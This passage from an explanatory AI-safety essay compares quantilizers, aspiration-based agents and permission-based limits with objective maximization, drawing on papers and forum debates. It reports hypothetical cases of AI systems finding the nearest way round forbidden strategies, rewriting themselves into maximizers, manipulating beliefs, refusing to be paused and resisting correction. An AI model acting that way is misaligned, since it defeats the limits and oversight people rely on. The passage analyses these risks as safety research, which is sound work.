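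*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* reduces the computation by assuming that the hidden cost is an unknown penalty added to the reward at each step. If each step also counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the best policy can depend on the current state alone, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This penalty could cover a low lake, but it could cover harm from a pattern across days, such as the alternating floods and dry spells that killed the fish, only if the state also records earlier releases.

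Guarantees also weaken when an agent has to move between states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents that see a false reward in some states. Suppose 20 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but the true reward in two of them is 0. An agent that maximizes the reward it sees may settle in one of those two. An agent that picks one of the 20 at random and stays there earns at least 0.9 × 18/20 = 0.81 on average. But if it has to travel between good states to collect reward, it may spend little of its time in them, and the guarantee can become much weaker.

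A further obstacle is how to train a quantilizer. One participant in a discussion of risk-averse AI on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls this an open problem.

### Aspiration-based designs

Margins, barriers and quantilizers all assume a quantity that the agent tries to increase. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies agents without such a quantity. People instead give the agent an *aspiration*, a range in which some variable should fall. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The project distinguishes this from satisficing because a satisficer still treats more as better.

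In the simplest version, the agent has to bring the expected total of some quantity to a target. It needs a model of the task to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each action. A crude method would be to toss a weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize the total throughout. The average would meet the target, as it did when an agent mixed the cautious and bold policies, but every run would be extreme. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect if it used this method.

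The project's algorithm instead works step by step:

1. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if the agent can still reach it after that action, and otherwise the nearest total it can reach.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
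4. After the action, set a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals now within reach.

Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It always arrives before closing time if it walks, but only two times in three if it takes the bus.

| Action | Apples within reach, on average | Target for the action |
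|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying and walking as its two actions, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 2.5. If it picks staying and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus can meet the target by itself. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives, the new target is the same fraction of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so the robot buys a second pack with probability 1/4, and the average is again 2.5.

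The project's researchers prove that if the agent's model is correct, the agent meets its target in expectation whichever pair it picks in the second step. Maximization allows less choice, because usually only one policy, or a few equally good ones, maximizes a quantity. Requiring an exact average removes only one dimension from the space of policies, and requiring a range usually removes none.

### Fourteen apples in a week

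Another of the project's examples shows how hard it is to use this freedom well. An agent has to come home with 14 apples after a week. Each day it can harvest up to six whole apples or eat up to six, which gives almost 63 million possible plans.

| Goal | Plans that meet it |
|---|---|
| As many apples as possible (42) | 1 |
| Exactly 14 apples | 965,644 |
| 12 to 16 apples | 4,866,534 |

Choosing the least extreme of these plans can still lead the agent to harvest the maximum. Suppose a plan is more extreme the further the target lies from the middle of the totals the agent can still reach. If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, the six remaining days can bring the total to anywhere from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, and the middle of that range is *a*. The value of *a* closest to the target of 14 is 6, so the agent harvests the maximum. The next day it needs 8 more and harvests 6 again.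 It harvests the last two on the third day and then rests.

If the agent instead minimizes the size of each day's harvest, it harvests nothing for the first four days, which is as long as it can wait and still reach 14 apples. It then has to harvest two on the fifth day and six on each of the last two.

| Rule | Harvest on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of what is still within reach | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
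| Keep each day's harvest small | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Minimize the sum of the two measures | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple by day 7 |

All three rules lead to the maximum harvest on at least one day, although two apples a day would have been enough. The second plan puts off all effort until the limits require it, just as the hurried driver puts off braking.

The researchers say the rules fail because they look only one step ahead. A rule that minimized the sum of the squared harvests over the whole week would choose two apples a day. But the researchers don't conclude that the agent should minimize a better measure. Any list of safety criteria may omit something, so strict minimization could repeat the original mistake with a new objective.

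They recommend using the criteria softly, by giving each candidate action a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). The loss measures how unsafe the action looks, and β sets how strongly the loss reduces the probability. For example, the loss might be the square of the day's harvest, with β set so that harvesting nothing is ten times as likely as harvesting six apples. Among harvests of zero to six apples, the agent would then consider zero about 25% of the time and six about 2.5% of the time. They favour keeping some randomness partly because some members of the team share an intuition that it tends to make agents safer.

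Heitzig doubts that choosing at random is enough, because unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare. He therefore wants explicit safety criteria to guide the choice. In the apple example, an agent that picked at random among the 965,644 plans that yield exactly 14 apples would have about a 75% chance of harvesting or eating the maximum of six on at least one day. Similarly, a random point in a high-dimensional region usually lies near its surface. Heitzig also doubts that an agent could choose at random among whole policies in a complex environment, because there are too many of them.

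A more basic objection is that a modest goal can still conflict with what people want. An agent that has to make a fixed number of paperclips, say a few trillion, isn't maximizing anything, but people may still be in its way. Heitzig accepts that this is a severe problem. He thinks such a system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps after a human jury has reviewed its plans, and he regards aspirations as one possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution.

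### Later results

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the algorithm to several quantities at once. The aspiration is a convex set of expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture of apples and oranges for at most one euro each. With d quantities, the agent first finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in that set. With two quantities, the expected totals of the three policies form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the policies.

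At each step, the agent picks one action from all those available, by any criteria its designers like. It also picks actions that pull the totals back towards the target, and it gives the first action as much probability as the aspiration allows. The aspiration set shifts and shrinks along the way so that it stays within reach. This can move even an agent that starts as a satisficer away from the maximum, because later aspirations can end below the highest attainable total even if the first one extends up to it.

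Dima and colleagues also propose longer-term safety criteria than those in the apple example. One of them, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state. As in the earlier work, they advise against letting any such criterion fully determine the action.

The guarantee covers only expected totals, so an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit could buy none half the time and twenty the other half, unless another criterion discourages such variation. The guarantee also requires a correct model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. The paper's numerical experiments measure how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies, not whether the resulting behaviour is safer.

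Learning such behaviour without a model has proved harder. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, from a two-month internship supervised by Heitzig, reports promising results when an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs, but weaker results in more complex settings. However, Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with a single quantity that suggest learning is feasible.

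A related approach keeps the soft choice but gives the agent a quantity to increase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes agents that tend to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such an objective in stages, starting with how well each person could attain each goal and ending with a long-term total for everyone.

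The 2025 paper uses simple model situations and a small simulated world to suggest that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers, and that they would ask for confirmation before causing irreversible changes. It also finds that they might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let people pause them. It leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since the agents would act this way only when doing so increased total human power by the paper's measure.

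## Whether permission-based goals only relocate the alignment problem

The *alignment problem* is getting an AI system to do what people actually want. The *relocation claim* is that permission-based goals only move this problem from the objective to the constraints and the selection rule. Margins, barriers, quantilizers and aspirations all depend on people getting something right, such as the size of an error, the base distribution or the safety criteria, so a sceptic may conclude that stating goals as permitted sets gains very little.

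The argument for the claim has five premises, the last of which draws on the other four:

1. A permission does not fix behaviour, so something must select an action.
2. In a capable agent, whatever selects acts as if it had an objective.
3. Actions at the boundary of the permitted set serve that objective best.
4. The set people write down differs from the set they intend, and the difference matters most at the boundary.
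5. Safety therefore requires either a correct set or a selector that shares people's aims, and achieving either one is the original alignment problem.

### Good enough as an outcome and as a choice

Unless only one permitted action remains, as for the driver 40 m from the wall, something must select among the permitted actions. But if all of them are acceptable, it doesn't matter much which one the agent selects.

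Whether designers can write such a set depends on what they mean by "acceptable". Moral philosophers have debated a similar question about *satisficing consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have had better ones. The view appeals to people who think that always requiring the best outcome is too demanding. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that every version permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

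Suppose the lake is at level 8 and will stay there if the operator leaves the valve alone. Everyone would like it to stay high, but any level from 2 upwards counts as good enough. By that standard, an operator who spends three days draining the lake to level 2 for no reason has done nothing wrong.

*How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* gives a more serious example, in which someone can save ten people either by using a sandbag or by killing an innocent person. The paper argues that satisficing consequentialism must permit the killing to avoid making unreasonable demands. Killing one person to save ten leaves nine more people alive than doing nothing, which may well be enough to meet a modest threshold.

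Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair the view by limiting how much willpower morality can demand, while still requiring people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. This would forbid draining the lake, since leaving the valve alone takes no effort and has a better result. Slater argues in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that the repaired view still permits needlessly bad choices.

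The same difficulty affects a regulator who sets the lower mark at 2 to allow for droughts. The regulator may have accepted that bad weather will bring the lake that low one year in ten, but not that a seller will keep it there every year. The regulator could forbid pointless reductions, but would then have to say which outcomes are worse than others, and that brings back part of the ranking that a permission lets people avoid.

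Bradley's objection is more damaging to a moral theory than to a safety limit. A theory of right action fails if it permits pointless harm, whereas a safety limit only has to rule out outcomes people can't accept. If people could live with a lake at level 2 every year, the operator who drains it to that level wastes water but causes no disaster.

### Whether a selector must have an objective

The claim that permission-based goals only relocate the alignment problem requires an objective that the agent can usually serve better by going further. In one sense every selector acts as if it had an objective, because anyone can construct a function after the fact that the selector's behaviour maximizes. For example, an operator who always releases 2 units maximizes a function that is worth 1 at a release of 2 and 0 everywhere else. But this function peaks inside the permitted set, so it gives the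 operator no reason to go to the boundary.

An agent that seems to settle for enough may still be maximizing a broader objective. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, gives the example of selling a house. An owner may reasonably accept $150,000 even if a better offer would probably come later, but it would be irrational to take $150,000 when a $160,000 offer is also available. If being good enough were a sufficient reason, it would justify the lower price in both cases. The owner more likely accepts $150,000 in the first case because waiting would take time and cause worry. The owner gets less money but still maximizes an objective that includes time and peace of mind.

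Tenenbaum doubts that this explanation covers every case. Most human ends are vague and take time to pursue. Someone who wants to run a marathon usually has no exact date in mind. Many dates would do, but someone who puts it off for too long will never run one. Tenenbaum argues that people can't maximize when pursuing such ends, so a rational person needs a rule that permits settling for enough. If so, an agent can be capable and rational without a precise objective. That is some evidence against the second premise, though it concerns what rationality allows rather than what engineers are likely to build.

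### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

A satisficer needs some way to choose among acceptable options, and one of those options may be to stop being a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considers an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. A 90% chance of having made ten is enough to meet this goal. If the agent can rewrite its own program, it can also pursue the goal by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected total is at least as high as a satisficer's. This is the easier route when the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-designed rules prevent every variant of this self-modification.

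Commenters on the post replied that a satisficer has no reason to change once it has reached its target, and that below its target it could make the same decisions as a maximizer without rewriting itself. A commenter called BruceyB then described a game show in which rewriting is necessary. A contestant named Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten.

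| Sally's rule | If she loses | If she wins | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything that meets the target | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Always take the most she can get | 8 | 10 | 9 |

As a satisficer, Sally knows she would accept the nine paperclips if she won, so before the toss her expected total is only 8.5. She can raise it to 9 by turning herself into a maximizer first.

A satisficer that chooses whole plans in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it would plan from the start to refuse the nine paperclips. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. But in this example the target of 9 is also the highest total Sally can expect, so any agent that meets it has to maximize. With a target of 8.8, she would have to refuse the nine paperclips only 60% of the time, and with a target of 8.5, she would never have to refuse them. Another commenter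 pointed out that when several plans meet the target, the satisficer's original rule for breaking ties still applies.

Some commenters proposed capping the value of paperclips instead, so that any beyond the ninth are worth nothing. An agent with this cap would turn down a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer could accept it, since the gamble's expected payoff is ten paperclips. The capped agent, however, is a maximizer from the start. It can always become slightly more certain that it has nine paperclips, so it may keep counting them forever. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that they were using the same word for both this design and Armstrong's, which tends to become a maximizer.

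Another commenter thought the more serious danger was that a satisficer would build a maximizing helper to gather resources. This could happen even if the satisficer never changed itself, and the helper might keep going long after the satisficer had met its goal. The researchers who developed aspiration-based designs accept that a rule against maximizing would also have to forbid causing others to maximize, but leave this problem outside their project.

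### Agents with an upper limit as well

Armstrong later described agents that resist becoming maximizers. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, the agent has to keep its expected utility between two bounds, and becoming a maximizer could push that utility above the upper bound. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why satisficers are different. If one plan meets a satisficer's threshold, every plan with a higher expected utility meets it too, so maximizing is acceptable to any satisficer that has an acceptable plan.

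The 2017 post gives an example with three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. One becomes unavailable at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. The agent must decide in advance on a rule that keeps its average value between 4 and 6.

| Rule | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Always the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
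| 5 if possible, otherwise 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 if possible, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The last rule meets the goal, but its preferences are circular, so no ranking of the three actions could produce it. Every strict ranking gives an average outside the range. An agent could also meet the goal by taking 5 whenever possible and tossing a coin between 0 and 10, but a ranking that treats 0 and 10 as equal would also allow it to always take 10 over 0.

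These agents show that the second premise is not a general law, but they give little reassurance about safety. *Agents that don't become maximisers* acknowledges that an upper bound on expected utility does not rule out mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. An agent that has to keep its expected utility between 0.8 and 1 could follow a ruthless, fully successful plan 90% of the time and do nothing of value otherwise. Armstrong adds in the comments that the design is highly unstable and that such an agent would usually soon rewrite itself as something else.

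Without uncertainty, an agent with two bounds can also turn itself into a maximizer of a quantity that equals 1 when utility is between the bounds and 0 otherwise. Under uncertainty, it may avoid information. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to stay between 40% and 60% sure of a fact, and so is better off not watching a video that would settle it.

To support the relocation claim, the second premise only has to hold for the systems engineers build, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase a quantity.

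### Harm inside the boundary

The third premise holds only for some objectives. An owner who wants the lake at 6 never approaches the licence's limits, and some trained agents stayed well below their own limits.

The relocation claim can hold without this premise, however. The permission fails if the selector prefers an action that the written set permits but people would reject. For example, the operator who followed electricity prices killed the fish while keeping the lake well inside its limits.

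### Nearest unblocked strategies

*Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that written limits will keep missing what people intended. Suppose designers tell an AI to make people happy, and it finds that giving them heroin would score best. The designers add a rule against heroin. The AI still searches by the same criterion, so it's likely to find another drug with much the same effect. The designers forbid that drug too, and the AI seems to behave well until it gains new abilities, which give it new ways to do nearly the same thing.

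The page lists three conditions for this problem. The AI must be searching for ways to meet some criterion, the domain must be too rich for people to describe all the close alternatives, and the AI must lack a complete definition of what counts as good there. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight squares is a disguised version of it. Chess is too complicated for people to list the winning moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't need to keep adding rules about bad positions. Most practical tasks are at least as rich as chess and have no such definition.

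*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI could learn a general restriction from examples of specific rules instead of obeying each rule to the letter. For instance, someone who objects when an AI breaks a white vase also wants it to spare vases of other colours. The paper doubts that this approach would work, because people value too many different things for a set of labelled examples to cover them all.

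*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. It argues that estimation error and misspecification both separate what developers intend from what a model learns to pursue, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. But if the dangerous point is unknown, whoever sets that limit faces the regulator's problem with the lower mark, and can only leave a margin without knowing whether it is wide enough.

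### Errors in one direction

*Nearest unblocked strategy* ends by recommending that designers list the kinds of action they permit, and define them conservatively, instead of listing those they forbid. A list of permissions excludes options that nobody has thought of, which a list of prohibitions would allow.

The main advantage a permitted set can have over an objective is that the people who write the set can leave out every action they are unsure about, so nearly all their errors rule out acceptable actions rather than allow harmful ones. An objective for a maximizer has to rank all the available options, including unfamiliar ones, and the maximizer will pick a bad option if the objective ranks it above every good one.

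Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, 100 of which are bad, and each bad action has a 1% chance of being ranked above all the good ones by the designers' objective. If these errors are independent, an agent that maximizes the objective has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of picking a bad action. Suppose instead that the designers permit only 50 familiar actions, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance that the set contains any bad action is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. This limit holds whether or not the designers' errors about the 50 actions are independent, and however the agent selects from the set.

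An objective that gives the lowest score to all 950 unfamiliar actions would also keep a maximizer within the 50 familiar ones, so one could object that the improvement comes from familiarity and not from using a set. But such an objective is a permission in another form. The advantage comes from being able to rule out actions when designers don't know whether they are acceptable, and designers lose it if they use the objective to score unfamiliar actions on their merits.

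Familiar actions can also form an unfamiliar plan, as they did for the seller who applied a quantilizer every day. A cautious set must therefore restrict states or sequences as well as single actions.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument about the motives of AI systems in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training will give AI systems strange drives, and that these will lead powerful systems to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI optimized a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard, the result would be almost worthless to people. But he thinks designers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue (for example, to seize power or resist being shut down).

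Such refusals apply to actions, so they don't require the AI to want the same future as people do. They also only have to work in the situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares this with image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough to use even though it misidentifies specially altered pictures that would never fool a person.

Carlsmith concedes that relying on an AI's refusals doesn't remove the problem of unblocked strategies. If the AI also has some long-term goal, it may look for the nearest rogue option that its refusals don't cover. Designers must also ensure that the refusals carry over to new situations, possibly the first time failure would be catastrophic. Strange motives make this harder because people can't easily predict how they will apply. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful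 than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

### The cost of caution

Making a permitted set smaller can leave the agent with no way to stay inside it. Suppose the reservoir's inflow varies between 1 and 3, and the operator sees each day's inflow before choosing a release. If the licence permits releases from 1 to 3, the operator can always match the inflow and hold the lake at any level. If a cautious regulator narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.5 to protect the fish, the operator can no longer match inflows below 1.5 or above 2.5.

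If the inflow stays at 3, the lake rises by at least half a unit a day. Even from a starting level of 2, it reaches the upper mark of 10 within 16 days and is above it by the next day. The viability kernel is therefore empty when the operator must allow for a long wet spell, even though the limits on the lake and the river each seem reasonable separately.

Once the lake is full, the operator has to break one of the limits and flood either the lake's shore or the river. The licence doesn't specify which would be worse, so somebody still has to rank the two harms. Writing the limits only postponed this decision, and the operator may now have to make it in a hurry.

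Doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback, since a dam operator whose lake is nearly full has to release some water. Designers who remove doubtful actions from the permitted set have to check that at least one action is left in every state the system can reach.

More often, the permitted set makes the AI safe but not very useful. An AI that may only decline requests will rarely do harm, but people will want to loosen its limits or use a less cautious system. In the example with 1,000 actions, the designers also exclude at least 850 good ones, perhaps including the only ones that would solve the user's problem.

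### Moving the problem and shrinking it

The claim that permission-based goals only relocate the alignment problem is most convincing when a capable optimizer works in an open-ended domain under a list of prohibitions, and a single omission could cause irreversible harm. To write that list, people would have to foresee almost everything they care about, which is about as hard as writing a good objective. The claim is least convincing when people worry about a few well-understood harms and can permit only familiar actions, because writing the limits may then be much easier than saying what would be best.

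The fifth premise covers only the extremes, a correct set or a selector that shares people's aims. It leaves out the intermediate cases, sets that are roughly right and selectors that are somewhat biased. In the recommendation example, floors well below the best level still removed most of the loss.

More generally, if people can put a value on the worst outcome a set permits, the loss from a bad selector is at most the difference between that value and the best attainable one, whatever the selector optimizes for. Supporters of the relocation claim can reply that this bound depends on what the set protects. If the set leaves out something that can fall without limit, nobody knows how bad the worst permitted outcome is, and the problem may be as large as before.

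People can also check the set and the selector separately. Aubin's proof about the regulation map covers every selector, so engineers can replace the selector without repeating the proof, though they still have to trust the model the proof relies on.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the selector would choose something terrible if it could, so the chance of disaster is 20% when its actions are unrestricted. If it must choose from a permitted set, and there is a 10% chance that the set includes something terrible, a disaster requires both faults. Its chance is then 2% if the faults are independent. If they tend to occur together, for example because the same people overlooked the same danger twice, the chance can rise to at most 10%.

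The 20% may not stay fixed, though. A more capable selector is more likely to find whatever the set wrongly permits. People may also become less careful about the selector once they have a set to rely on, as the Munich taxi drivers drove less carefully with better brakes.

### Safety measures as a new objective

Researchers developing aspiration-based designs ran into the relocation problem when they considered how an agent should combine several safety measures. If the agent adds up the scores, a very good score on one measure can make up for a dangerous score on another. It could instead use the measures as filters, discarding the actions that do badly on one measure, then those that do badly on the next. But each filter defines another permitted set, and the agent still needs a way to choose among the actions that remain.

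The researchers admit that any such combination could itself be a misspecified objective. This is a considerable concession to the claim that permission-based goals only relocate the alignment problem, since they set out to avoid objectives altogether.

Suppose 20 actions pass all the filters, and the one with the best score is dangerous in a way the measures don't capture. A strict minimizer of the combined measure always takes it. An agent that chooses among the 20 with equal probability takes it 5% of the time, and one that favours better scores, as the researchers recommend, takes it more often than that. Choosing at random doesn't supply the missing criterion, but it reduces the expected harm from leaving it out. If most of the 20 actions were dangerous in the same way, choosing at random would hardly help.

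### A person as the selector

Designers can have the system list permitted actions and let a person choose, instead of giving the system a second objective. The person may notice dead fish in the river even though the licence has no rule about them. The person already has human values, so the designers don't have to write them down.

Having a person choose from a list of permitted actions works for a reservoir's weekly schedule but not for a car that has to brake within a second. It also depends on how the system makes the list. If there are 1,000 permitted schedules and the system shows the five that earn the most, it has already used its own objective to reject the other 995. All five may alternately flood the river and leave it dry. The person could ask for schedules with a steadier flow, but only after realizing that the flow matters.

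A human selector can also choose badly. Bradley's objection is about people, and a set that permits needless harm permits it no matter who chooses.

### Who may revise the set

If people can revise the permitted set, an error in it may do only temporary harm. A regulator who sees fish dying can limit how much the river's flow varies the following year, and the fish may recover. They can't recover if the species has already disappeared from the river.

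*Nearest unblocked strategy* allows that even a long series of patches might end well, provided the AI keeps checking new kinds of plan with its users, hides nothing from the programmers, lets them change its goals, and does nothing disastrous before they have changed them. The page advises against relying on this, and these conditions are themselves requirements on how the AI chooses its actions.

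But these demands are smaller than complete agreement with human values. Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's distinction between a *sovereign* AI, whose goals are so good that people could safely let it act without correction, and a *corrigible* one, whose goals are imperfect but which remains safe, roughly because it follows instructions and accepts correction. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign AI may be notably harder to build. If he is right, the fifth premise conflates two problems of different difficulty, because a selector may be safe enough to work under revisable limits long before anyone could trust it without them.

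Yudkowsky and Soares think that attempts to build corrigible AI will fail too, because a system with imperfect goals usually has a reason to resist correction. The reservoir's early seller, who would gain from a lower mark, has such a reason. If the seller could edit the licence directly, the mark would offer no protection.
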